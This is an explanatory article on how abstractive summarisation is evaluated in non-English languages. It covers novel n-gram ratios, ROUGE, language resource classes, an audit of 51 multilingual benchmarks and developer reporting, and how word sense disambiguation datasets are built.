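# Gaps in non-English benchmarks and what they mean for claims about abstractive summarisation

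## How summaries are written and scored by machine

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Most current summarisers are language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, each consisting of a fixed dataset, a task and a scoring rule. English has many summarisation benchmarks, but many other languages have one or none, and those that exist usually use news articles. A claim such as "this model summarises Swahili well" may therefore be based on five hundred news stories and a count of matching words. Judging such a claim requires knowing how the model writes summaries, what the dataset contains and how the score is calculated.

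### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summariser copies sentences or passages from the source text and joins them. An abstractive summariser writes a shorter version in new wording. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021), a collection of BBC news articles in 44 languages, gives an example of an abstractive summary of an article about Yahoo. The article ends with the remark that a move into e-book advertising could boost the company's shrinking revenues. The summary makes the same point in different words, describing the adverts as a way to "stimulate its earnings".

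Extractive methods came first and for a long time worked better. But sentences taken from different parts of an article may not fit together, and long, tangled sentences are copied unchanged. Abstractive summaries can be shorter and smoother, but rewording can introduce errors. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020) describe a summariser for Slovene in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Abstractive Summarizer to Less-resource Language* and list the usual errors: repeated phrases, meaningless sentences, poor choice of content, and misreported facts such as the wrong winner of a football match. Models with no mechanism for copying words from the source also tend to drop proper names.

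In practice the two methods mix. The English model that Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja adapted to Slovene first picks out the important sentences and then paraphrases them. People also tend to keep names, figures and stock phrases from the source and reword the rest. Dahan and Stanovsky (2024) surveyed 133 datasets in *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* and found that many dataset makers no longer state whether their summaries are extractive or abstractive. They argue that the two-way division is no longer useful and that abstractiveness is a matter of degree.

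The usual measure of that degree is the novel n-gram ratio, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, applied to both extractive and abstractive systems. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so a 1-gram is a single word and a 2-gram a pair of neighbours. The ratio is

novel n-gram ratio = (n-grams in the summary that do not occur in the source) ÷ (all n-grams in the summary)

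In an invented example, the source is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge because repairs would cost too much," and the summary is "The council will close an old bridge to save money." Four of the summary's ten words ("will", "an", "save", "money") do not occur in the source, so the ratio for single words is 4/10, or 40%. Of its nine word pairs, only "the council" and "old bridge" occur in the source, so the ratio for pairs is 7/9, or 78%. A summary that copied the source's first ten words would score zero on both.

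The ratio is easy to compute in any language whose words a program can separate, which explains much of its popularity. But an error can raise it. If the summary had wrongly said "an old tunnel", the single-word ratio would have risen to 50%, because "tunnel" is also new. A high ratio can mean skilful paraphrase or invention, so *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) treats high abstractiveness as a reason to check a summary by hand. The paper also criticises the ratio for treating each item as either new or old, with no grades between, and for ignoring document length. Length matters because a long article contains more different words, which leaves fewer that could count as new.

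Across the datasets that Dahan and Stanovsky plotted, the single-word ratio runs from 0% to about 40%. Hasan and colleagues report that 13% of summary words are new in CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used English dataset whose summaries are the bullet points that accompany news stories. In XSum, whose one-sentence summaries come from the BBC, 36% of words and 83% of word pairs are new. The single-word figure is 32% for the English part of XL-Sum and close to 50% for both Arabic and Russian. Arabic and Russian change the forms of words a good deal, and a source word with a different ending counts as new, just as "repair" would in the bridge example, where the source has "repairs". The higher figures are therefore not enough to show that BBC editors paraphrase more freely in those languages.

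Models tend to copy more than people do. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that human writers used a larger share of new n-grams in one-sentence summaries of scientific abstracts than every large language model in the comparison. Among the models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss reworded most, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed closer to the source. Similarly, *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) reports that mT5, a multilingual model from Google, used less new wording than the human summaries in the test set after further training on summaries in less-resourced languages. So a model can do respectably on a highly abstractive dataset while its own summaries are much less abstractive.

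### What a summarisation dataset holds

Each item in a summarisation dataset pairs a source text with a reference summary, against which researchers score the model's summary. The dataset's makers divide these pairs into training, development (or validation) and test parts. The model learns from the training part. Its developers use the smaller development part to choose settings, and keep the test part for the final score. If test items leak into the training data, a problem known as contamination, the score may reflect memory more than the ability to summarise.

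Datasets differ in the proportion of items set aside for validation and testing. Žagar and Robnik-Šikonja had 117,563 Slovene news items for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. XSum, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019), has 204,045 training items, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing. Hasan and colleagues collected just over a million pairs, about 301,000 of them English, and set aside 500 pairs for development and 500 for testing in each language. That leaves Scottish Gaelic, which has 1,101 pairs in all, with 101 for training.

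A reference summary is one acceptable answer among many. In XL-Sum it is the bold paragraph of one or two sentences that opens a BBC article, and in the Slovene set it is the first paragraph of an agency report. Journalists wrote these paragraphs for their readers, and a program later paired them with the rest of the text. Another journalist would have written a different paragraph, which would affect the score.

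### ROUGE: counting shared words

The standard score is ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences the model's summary shares with the reference. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of recent summarisation papers. The next most common measure was BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the two texts and appeared in 44%.

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference. Suppose the summary has *s* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *m*. Precision is *m/s*, the share of the summary that matches the reference. Recall is *m/r*, the share of the reference that the summary covers. Papers usually report the F1 score, which balances the two and equals 2*m*/(*s* + *r*). ROUGE-2 does the same with word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

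Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday" and the model's summary is "the minister quit on Monday". Each has five words and they share four, so ROUGE-1 is 8/10 = 0.8. Each has four word pairs and they share two, "the minister" and "on Monday", so ROUGE-2 is 4/8 = 0.5. The longest common subsequence is "the minister … on Monday", which has four words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.8. Other summaries score as follows against the same reference.

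| Model's summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the minister quit on Monday | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| the minister married on Monday | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| on Monday the minister quit | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| the minister quit | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| she stepped down at the start of the week | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The false summary in the second row scores the same as the true one above it, and the correct paraphrase in the last row scores almost nothing. Real summaries are longer, and some of this evens out over hundreds of items. But the problem directly affects abstractive summarisation, which is meant to use new wording. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of several languages, hypothesises that word-overlap scores become less reliable once more than 35% of a summary's words are new. Counting matching words also causes problems in languages that mark grammar with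 word endings or are written without spaces.

Papers often multiply the scores by 100, and a newcomer may mistake them for percentages of perfection. *References Matter* took three English collections in which several people had summarised each document, and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L scores on the three collections were about 29, 27 and 25. The mT5 model that Hasan and colleagues trained reached 29.6 on English XL-Sum. These results can't be compared directly because the texts and references differ, but they do show that a well-written summary can score near 30 and that nobody should expect 100.

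The choice of reference also affects which model ranks highest. In the same study, the researchers picked one human reference per document at random, ranked the systems by score, and repeated this a hundred times. The ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately. Learned metrics, which use a neural network to compute scores, gave steadier rankings. Most summarisation datasets have a single reference per text, so a small lead in ROUGE might have been reversed if someone else had written the references.

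### Word meanings and names

Two older language tasks often come up alongside summarisation in discussions of missing benchmarks. Word sense disambiguation (WSD) means deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence, choosing from a list called a sense inventory. In "The bank gave way on Sunday after three days of rain", a WSD system should take "bank" to mean the edge of a river rather than a financial institution. Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text and labelling each by type. In "Amina Yusuf joined Unilever in Nairobi", an NER system should label "Amina Yusuf" as a person, "Unilever" as an organisation and "Nairobi" as a place.

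A summariser can fail at either point. A model that misread the first sentence might write "A lender failed on Sunday", which is fluent and short but wrong. Summaries also get names wrong, and sometimes the reference contributes to the problem. Hasan and colleagues mention a reference summary that contains the phrase "President-elect Joe Biden", although the article never gives his first name. A model that supplies "Joe" from memory matches one more word of that reference than a model that keeps strictly to the article.

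Scores on word sense disambiguation (WSD) and named entity recognition (NER) cannot stand in for a summarisation test in languages that lack one. A WSD system chooses a word's meaning from a list, and an NER system labels words already on the page. Neither has to decide which of forty sentences matter, condense them into one, or write any text. An NER system finds the same two names in "Ghana beat Togo" and "Togo beat Ghana" and can get full marks on both, but a summariser that confused the two sentences would report the wrong winner. A poor NER score might indicate a problem with how a model handles names in that language, but a good score does not show whether the model can select and condense information. In *ABAQUS*, an index of existing resources for 8,168 languages, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) make the general point that a language's presence in one benchmark does not guarantee that anyone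 has evaluated it on other tasks.

### Six classes of language

Counts of benchmarks usually group languages by how much data they have. The most common grouping comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), who sorted about 2,500 languages into six clusters in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They used two measures. The first was labelled data, meaning datasets to which people have added answers or annotations, as listed in the catalogues of two distributors, the LDC and ELRA. The second was unlabelled text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages.

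| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
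| 4 | Underdogs | text on a par with class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues counted each dataset as one unit regardless of its size, reasoning that different tasks need very different amounts of data. Their classes therefore reflect how many resources a language has, but not how good those resources are or whether any of them concern summarisation.

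The scheme is also six years old. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, call it foundational but note that it predates modern large language models and that the web text available for many languages has since changed considerably. They sort languages into four tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages, with fewer than five million words at the bottom and more than a hundred billion at the top. Massoud and Ahmadi checked the old classes against their own index, which combines text, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences into a score from 0 to 100. The classes still work as a rough ranking. When two languages came from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the classes can describe an individual language badly, since they account for only 61% of the variation in scores,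 and class 0 alone stretches from 0 to 60.

Authors also define "low-resource" differently. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, apply the term to classes 0 to 2. So does *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, which calls class 3 mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 high-resource. Hasan and colleagues suggest calling a language low-resource if it has fewer than 15,000 training pairs in their dataset, XL-Sum. Under that rule, Japanese counts as low-resource even though it is one of the seven Winners, because XL-Sum has only 7,585 Japanese pairs. Bengali, in class 3, also counts as low-resource. This can make sense, because a language can be rich in text and translation data but still have very little data for training or testing a summariser.

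### Four claims of rising strength

When a paper or a company reports that a model "can summarise" in some language, the words may carry any of four claims:

1. The model scores well on this dataset.
2. It summarises this kind of text well in this language.
3. It summarises well in this language.
4. It summarises well across languages.

Hasan and colleagues trained one mT5 model on many languages together and another on Bengali alone. On 500 Bengali test pairs, the multilingual model had a ROUGE-2 score of 11.43 and the Bengali-only model 9.50. This supports the claim that the multilingual model does better on this measure, provided the test pairs had not leaked into its training data. The scores do not establish that it summarises Bengali news well. That would also require evidence that the reference paragraphs are sound summaries of their articles and that Bengali readers tend to prefer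 the higher-scoring output.

The third claim covers everything a Bengali speaker might want summarised, including court rulings, meetings and medical leaflets. News articles are a special case because reporters put the main facts first. Dahan and Stanovsky note that a program that only outputs the opening sentences can often score well on them. Evidence for the third claim would have to come from texts that are organised differently.

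The fourth claim extends to languages that nobody has tested. Hasan and colleagues do not go that far, but they move quickly from scores to a stronger claim. From ROUGE-2 scores close to the English one, they conclude that their dataset can help to generate summaries effectively "for all languages tested", including the low-resource ones. For most low-resource languages, the evidence is weaker than a ROUGE score on news. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that these languages typically have tests for one to three kinds of task, mainly translation and classification. They judged this far too narrow a basis for claims of general competence.

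## Counts of which languages have which tests

Uppadhyay and colleagues reached that judgement by counting which languages appear in which tests. In their audit, which they drafted in April 2026 and revised in October, they also recorded what tasks the tests set and where the material came from. This kind of count can show that a language is missing from a collection of tests or appears in it only once, but not whether a test is any good or how well a model handles the language.

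### The design of the audit

Uppadhyay and colleagues searched the literature, leaderboards and community repositories, and chose 51 publicly released benchmarks. Some are old and widely cited, such as XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Others are recent community projects for African or Indian languages. Twenty-two of the 51 are suites or mixtures that reuse existing datasets. To avoid counting the same dataset more than once, the team broke the benchmarks down into 242 distinct datasets and counted dataset–language pairs. A dataset with material in Hausa, Zulu and Irish counts as three pairs, and the whole collection has about 2,400.

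Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, first listed the datasets in each benchmark paper and their languages. For each dataset, it recorded whether the content was translated from another language, typically English, whether native speakers took part in the annotation, and whether the content is culturally grounded, meaning that it reflects the place where people speak the language. It gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each answer. Human reviewers then checked the answers against the papers, dataset descriptions and repositories, and corrected any errors. Software flagged datasets with missing or uncertain answers, which the reviewers had to examine. Language families and scripts came from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and resource levels from the six classes of Joshi and colleagues.

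The lists of datasets and languages are the most reliable part of the result, because a reviewer can check them directly against a paper. Judgments of cultural grounding are much more subjective. Uppadhyay and colleagues give no figure for how often the reviewers overruled the model, so small differences in the three properties deserve little weight.

### Languages with only one test

The 51 benchmarks cover 219 languages from 29 families. Coverage is very uneven, but the best-known figure for this is wrong. In the October version, Uppadhyay and colleagues write that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset. Elsewhere they give the number as 48 of 219 and call this 37%, but it is 22%.

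The April draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues explains the confusion. Its chart shows 48 languages (22%) in only one *dataset*, while its text gives 82 languages (37%) in only one *benchmark*. Both calculations are correct. During the revision, Uppadhyay and colleagues changed the unit from benchmarks to datasets, and apparently replaced 82 with 48 but kept the old percentage. Readers can rely on 22% for datasets and 37% for benchmarks, but not on 36% for datasets.

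The same change seems to have affected the figure for the best-covered languages. In the draft, Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more "benchmarks", which the revision changes to "datasets". The draft's chart shows up to about 70 datasets for a single language, so "benchmarks" is probably right.

Whether we count datasets or benchmarks matters for replication, which means checking a result on a second, independent test. The collection allows no such check for the 48 languages with one dataset. At least 34 of the 82 languages with one benchmark have two or more datasets, but each language's datasets belong to a single suite, and the people who assembled it may have made the same mistakes in all of them.

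Even datasets with different names can share their text. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), which tracks model performance across many languages, uses both FLORES+, a translation test in 200 languages, and SIB-200, a test of sorting the same sentences by topic. A language with these two tests has two datasets but only one set of sentences, so any translation errors in them would affect both scores. So 22% is a low estimate of the share of languages without an independent check.

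The audit's 51 benchmarks are only a sample. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) examines more than 2,000 non-English benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. *MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading test outside the sample, covers more than 300 languages, compared with the audit's 219. A language absent from the audit may therefore have a test elsewhere.

*MultiWikiQA* covers so many languages by using a language model to write its questions. The model received a Wikipedia article and wrote two to ten questions in the article's language, with answers that had to appear in the article exactly as written. It was then told to reword the questions. This method makes it easy to cover another hundred languages, but a model taking the test can answer every question by copying a phrase from the article. The test requires no condensing or new wording, so it adds nothing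 to the evidence on abstractive summarisation.

### Tasks by resource level

About 65% of the audited languages belong to the two classes with the least data, but relative to the size of each class, this figure does not suggest that test makers have favoured low-resource languages. The table combines the class sizes from Joshi and colleagues with the counts that Uppadhyay and colleagues plotted in their draft. The last two columns give the share of each class's pairs that test translation and summarisation.

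| Class | Languages in class | Languages in audit | Dataset–language pairs | Pairs per language | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 67 | 177 | 2.6 | 29% | 2% |
| 1 Scraping-Bys | 222 | 76 | 638 | 8.4 | 18% | 3% |
| 2 Hopefuls | 19 | 17 | 344 | 20.2 | 16% | 3% |
| 3 Rising Stars | 28 | 28 | 470 | 16.8 | 14% | 4% |
| 4 Underdogs | 18 | 21 | 427 | 20.3 | 9% | 4% |
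| 5 Winners | 7 | 10 | 359 | 35.9 | 8% | 4% |

The audit has more languages in classes 4 and 5 than Joshi and colleagues put there, perhaps because it counts some varieties of a language separately. This hardly affects the comparison at the bottom of the scale, where 67 Left-Behinds, about 3% of the class, have a test in the sample. The Hopefuls have as many pairs per language as the Underdogs, despite having far less data. The Hopefuls include Zulu, and several of the recent suites concentrate on African languages.

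The gap is wider when counted by tasks than by pairs. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 categories, including translation, mathematics, coding and summarisation. The ten Winners have tests in a median of 14 categories, compared with one to three for most of the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2. More than half of the pairs for the Left-Behinds involve translation or classification (including sentiment), while coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each.

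In every class, only 2% to 4% of pairs test summarisation, or roughly 80 pairs in the entire collection. Even if each of those pairs covered a different language, more than half of the 219 languages would have no summarisation test in the sample. For the Left-Behinds, 2% of 177 pairs is three or four.

Part of the reason is how the sample was assembled. None of the 51 benchmarks is devoted to summarisation, which appears only in multi-task suites. XL-Sum, for example, is not listed as a separate benchmark. The audit is therefore good evidence that general multilingual suites neglect summarisation, but weaker evidence about how many summarisation datasets exist.

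Makers of broad comparisons also have a practical reason to leave summarisation out. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* combines tests of translation, classification, question answering and mathematics. It was designed to use parallel data, meaning the same items in as many languages as possible, so that scores would be comparable across languages. Where one of the hundred most spoken languages had no version of a test, machine translation supplied one. Summarisation data gathered from each language's own newspapers is not parallel, because the articles differ between languages.

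### Thin regions

In the audit's abstract, Uppadhyay and colleagues describe coverage of Oceania, the Americas and Central Asia as close to zero, but later they call entire regions "completely absent". Their counts support the first description. The table below uses the regional figures from the April draft and omits two languages labelled "Eurasia".

| Region | Languages | Dataset–language pairs | Pairs testing summarisation |
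|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 14 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 18 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 25 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 10 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 0 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 6 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 3 |
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 5 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 0 |

East Asia has six languages in the audit, with about 22 pairs each. The Americas have 14 languages, with fewer than two pairs each. The audit evidently counts Spanish as European, since Spanish tests alone would nearly equal the Americas' total, so the American row mainly covers indigenous languages. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and the audit found tests in two. Central Asia has better coverage than the Americas or Oceania, with nine languages and between six and seven pairs for each.

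The sample has no summarisation pairs for the Americas or Oceania, so it contains no benchmark score that could support a claim about summarising Quechua or Fijian. The lack of pairs is not evidence that models fail in these languages either. A model may have learned to write decent Quechua summaries from web text and practice in Spanish, or it may produce nonsense, and the table would be the same in both cases.

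Coverage of writing systems is similarly concentrated. Most of the audited languages use the Latin alphabet, while the Ethiopic, Khmer and Myanmar scripts appear in only one to three benchmarks each. Models split text into short pieces before processing it, and they do this less efficiently in some scripts than in others. If nearly all the tests are in Latin letters, they will miss problems of this kind.

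### Translated tests

Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of dataset–language pairs contain material translated from English, 36% contain material written in the language itself, and 8% are partly adapted. Of the 242 datasets themselves, however, 128 (53%) are original, 85 (35%) are translations, 15 are adaptations and 14 are mixtures.

Both sets of figures can be right, because a translated dataset usually covers more languages than an original one. Once the English questions exist, each further language needs only a translator. By a rough calculation, a translated dataset in the audit covers about 16 languages and an original one about seven. The dataset figure describes what test makers produce, while the pair figure describes the tests used when someone evaluates a model in many languages. The 56% is therefore the better guide to what a typical non-English test score is based on.

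The languages with the least data depend most on translation. Only about 20% of pairs for the Left-Behinds contain original material, compared with about 40% for the Winners. By region, Europe and East Asia rely most on translations, and Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the African share to datasets made from scratch, but one of their examples, the IrokoBench suite, is doubtful. It includes AfriMMLU and AfriMGSM, which *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* treats as subsets of tests that first appeared in English. The African share may therefore be too high, although one suite is unlikely to explain all of the difference from other regions.

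A count of datasets gives translated tests the same weight as locally made ones, but translation affects what a score means. Translated sentences often sound unnatural to native speakers, and the questions may assume knowledge common in Ohio but not in Accra. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* compared benchmark scores with local people's judgements and found a correlation of 0.68 for locally made tests and 0.47 for translated ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

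In the audit, the datasets with the strongest cultural grounding cover the fewest languages, and the suites that cover the most languages are the least grounded, so test makers seem to face a trade-off between the two. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks include information about the annotators' origin, ethnicity or education, and 17 include details of their pay.

Summarisation is a partial exception, because most summarisation datasets use news already published in the language. The text is therefore usually natural, but the paragraph used as a reference may not really be a summary.

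### The supply of summarisation datasets

For summarisation alone, the survey by Dahan and Stanovsky gives the fuller count, covering 133 datasets published between 2005 and 2024. They took most of them from papers at the main conferences on language processing and machine learning, and added datasets from workshops, shared competitions, language-specific journals and papers that introduced a new model along with a dataset. They checked by hand whether each dataset was available and excluded those that were not. They classified the datasets by seven properties, including language, kind of text, shape of the summaries and how researchers can obtain the data.

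The 133 datasets cover 104 languages, more than the audit's 80 or so summarisation pairs could cover. But 81 of those languages appear only in multilingual collections such as XL-Sum. The other 23, including English, have at least one dataset of their own. The survey's references include separate collections for Kurdish, Hungarian and Ukrainian. The number of languages rose steeply once researchers began publishing multilingual collections, so most of the growth came from a few large projects rather than from work on individual languages.

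This leaves most languages with little basis for comparison. The makers of a multilingual collection generally apply one method to every language in it. For example, they may use the opening paragraph of each news story as the summary in both Pashto and Portuguese, even if journalists in the two languages use that paragraph differently. A separate dataset for a language gives researchers a chance to notice such differences. In Dahan and Stanovsky's view, multilingual collections tend to give up quality for variety, and most non-English datasets consist of news. The count of 104 languages doesn't reflect either problem.

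The survey also covers some cross-lingual datasets, in which the source text is in one language and the summary in another. A dataset that pairs English articles with Hindi summaries does not test whether a model can summarise a Hindi article. For this reason, too, the number of languages with a dataset is an upper limit on the number with an ordinary summarisation test, at least among the datasets Dahan and Stanovsky found.

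Dahan and Stanovsky acknowledge that their search may have missed datasets for low-resource languages and papers from less established conferences. Such datasets are hard to find, even for specialists. No single catalogue could be searched by language, so a researcher looking for Somali data had to go through the multilingual collections one by one. Dahan and Stanovsky built a searchable website to help. They also found 39 papers that never name the language of their data, often because the writers took English for granted. Readers of these papers might mistake a result about English for a result about summarisation in general.

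Massoud and Ahmadi's index lists 8,168 languages. The audited tests cover under 3% of that number, and the surveyed summarisation datasets cover a little over 1%. Both searches were incomplete, so the true shares are somewhat higher, but the counts would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion that few languages are covered.

A count by language also hides differences within a language. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) point out that no popular dataset measured how performance varies between dialects. The leading English summarisation datasets contain the English of large British and American news sites. Arabic counts as one well-covered language in the audit, although a model's score on formal news Arabic is little evidence of how well it would summarise a conversation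 in Moroccan Arabic.

### Which tests researchers and companies use

Gehrmann and colleagues listed the datasets used to test new summarisation methods in 20 papers from 2021. Of the 27 datasets, two were not in English. CNN/Daily Mail was the most popular, with five uses, followed by XSum with four. Multilingual collections, including XL-Sum, had already appeared by then, so a lack of data was not the only reason for the shortage of non-English results. The sample is small and five years old, so it is no guide to current habits.

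The 20 papers used 27 datasets between them, and no dataset was used more than five times, so most of the methods had no test in common. Gehrmann and colleagues asked how the field could measure progress this way, or claim progress while studying only one language.

More recent evidence comes from the companies and institutes that release models. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model descriptions and blog posts for 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and eight were closed. The team asked five yes-or-no questions about each release:

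- Do the developers disclose the languages in the training data? (39% do)
- Do they report any multilingual test? (65%)
- Do they list the languages tested? (52%)
- Do they name a method for detecting contamination? (17%)
- Do they report the results of a contamination check? (13%)

Eight of the 23 releases (35%) came with no multilingual test result, and 20 (87%) came with no contamination analysis. With one point for each "yes", the open-weight models averaged 2.47 out of 5 and the closed models averaged 0.75. No developer of a closed model disclosed the mix of training languages. Aya, a family of multilingual models whose developers report results in 23 to 70 languages, had the best record.

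These percentages measure what developers publish. A company may test a model in forty languages without publishing the results, so a low score for openness does not mean its model is worse at Bengali, but the public has no way to check. Uppadhyay and colleagues give the example of Sarvam, a model trained on 22 Indian languages. Its published evaluation appears to rely on one new benchmark, scored by another language model. Without results on tests that other developers use, outsiders cannot easily compare Sarvam with rival models.

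Models are generally difficult to compare, because a grid with a row for each model and a column for each multilingual test would be 93% empty. The three tests that developers cite most often are INCLUDE (knowledge), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (mathematics), and each appears in only four of the 23 reports. Developers almost never report results on the locally written suites that Uppadhyay and colleagues rate most highly.

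The figures for the 23 releases did not change between the April draft and the October revision, so they cover nothing released after April 2026. They describe developers' habits over about two years. For later models, a claim about summarising a particular language needs a result from the model's documentation or from someone who has tested it.

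## Why tests of word meaning and of names are missing in many languages

Counts show which languages lack a test. Papers that introduce new datasets for word sense disambiguation (WSD) and named entity recognition (NER) partly explain why, because the dataset makers usually describe what they had to find, pay for or throw away. Both tasks depend on people who label text by hand. Where nobody could do this, researchers have used workarounds, each of which introduces its own errors.

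### What a WSD test needs

A word sense disambiguation (WSD) test needs a sense inventory, ordinary text, and trained annotators who choose one of the listed meanings for each word. A language can lack any one of these.

English has a standard inventory of word meanings in Princeton WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms into "synsets", one for each concept. The river and money meanings of "bank" belong to different synsets. *XL-WSD* (Pasini, Raganato and Navigli, 2021), a multilingual benchmark for word sense disambiguation, notes that no other language has an equally settled standard. Many languages have only small or old dictionaries. According to *SenWiCh* (Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues, 2025), the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary has more than a million entries each for German and Russian but fewer than 100,000 each for Punjabi and Marathi. *SenWiCh* used a dictionary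 from 1857 to list Marathi words with several meanings.

An inventory can also disappear. A 2010 competition included Dutch, but Pasini and colleagues could not reuse the data because the sense inventory is no longer available. Without it, nobody can look up which meaning each label refers to.

The next step is to find enough sentences that use each meaning. Goworek and colleagues give the example of a Kannada word that can mean "opinion" or "religion". In a random sample of sentences, 96% used it for "opinion" and 4% for "religion", so an annotator would read about 25 sentences to find one example of the rarer meaning. To speed up the search, the team built a tool in which a language model groups sentences that use the word in similar ways, and annotators choose from the groups. The rarer meaning appeared in 36% of the sentences the tool suggested.

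At 30 seconds a sentence, finding 1,000 examples of a rare meaning would take about 208 hours without such a tool and 23 with it, based on Goworek and colleagues' figures for Kannada. They estimate eight hours and one hour at the same rate, but eight hours is only enough to read 1,000 sentences, most of which would use the word in its common meaning. The search would also require some 25,000 sentences containing the word, which a language with little digital text may not have.

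The last step is labelling the words. The best-known English collection, SemCor, has 226,036 sense labels that annotators chose by hand in 352 documents of American English. *A Short Survey on Sense-Annotated Corpora* (Pasini and Camacho-Collados, 2018) reports that a labelled word in SemCor has an average of 6.8 possible meanings. Even at 30 seconds a label, the work would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year for one full-time annotator, and twice that if a second person checked every choice.

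Few other languages have similar tests. ELEXIS's *Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation and Entity Linking Algorithms*, a report from a European dictionary project, attributes the shortage to the time and money that labelling takes. It also says that the field's official competitions covered only English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, although the 2010 competition also included Chinese and Dutch.

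A test of word meaning is much easier to build when a good dictionary already exists, as a recent Latvian test shows. The makers of the Latvian WordNet had already linked example sentences to word meanings by hand. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) turns this data into a test by removing words with a single main meaning, ignoring finer subdivisions of meaning, and dividing the rest into training and test parts. The result has 1,821 words, 5,459 meanings and 54,364 labelled examples, with 500 words kept for testing. Latvian has fewer than two million native speakers, far fewer than Marathi or Punjabi, so such a test does not require a large population of speakers.

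### Sense labels without annotators

Word meanings can be labelled by a program instead of by hand. Pasini, Elia and Navigli (2018), in *Huge Automatically Extracted Training Sets for Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation*, used a program called Train-O-Matic to label Wikipedia sentences in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Chinese. The labels come from BabelNet, a network that merges WordNet, Wikipedia and other resources. Each BabelNet synset groups the words for one concept in many languages, such as English "computer" and French "ordinateur". By 2023, BabelNet covered 600 languages.

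Train-O-Matic first takes random walks through the network from each concept and treats the other concepts it reaches most often as close relations. Given the sentence "Messi didn't play the last match", it checks whether the other words are more closely related to the sporting "match" or the one that lights fires. If the two meanings get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the sentence's confidence score is the difference, 0.4. Train-O-Matic then keeps the sentences with the highest scores.

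This produced 12.7 million English labels, 56 times as many as SemCor has. But a WSD system trained on them scored 67.3 on a combined set of English tests, compared with 70.4 after training on SemCor. Always choosing each word's most frequent meaning scored 67.6. In the other languages, which had no equivalent of SemCor for training, the same system matched or beat the best earlier one in five of six tests. The labels can be useful for training, but they would make a poor test because they cover only nouns, the program keeps the sentences that are easiest for it to label, and a formula sets how many examples each meaning gets, regardless of how often that meaning occurs in real text.

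The accuracy of automatic labels is also unknown in most languages. SenseDefs, an automatically labelled collection listed by Pasini and Camacho-Collados, covers 263 languages, but its makers estimated the share of correct labels in only four, all European, at just over 80%. If nearly a fifth of a test's labels are wrong, a system that is always right will score little more than 80%.

A second method is to translate English text that already has labels. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Word Sense Disambiguation with Unified Sense Representation*, translated SemCor with Google Translate, then used another program to match each English word to its translation and copied the label across. In their example, the label on "plan" in an English sentence about workers is copied to "plan" in the French version. Of about 226,000 English labels, 181,000 transferred to French and 169,000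 to German.

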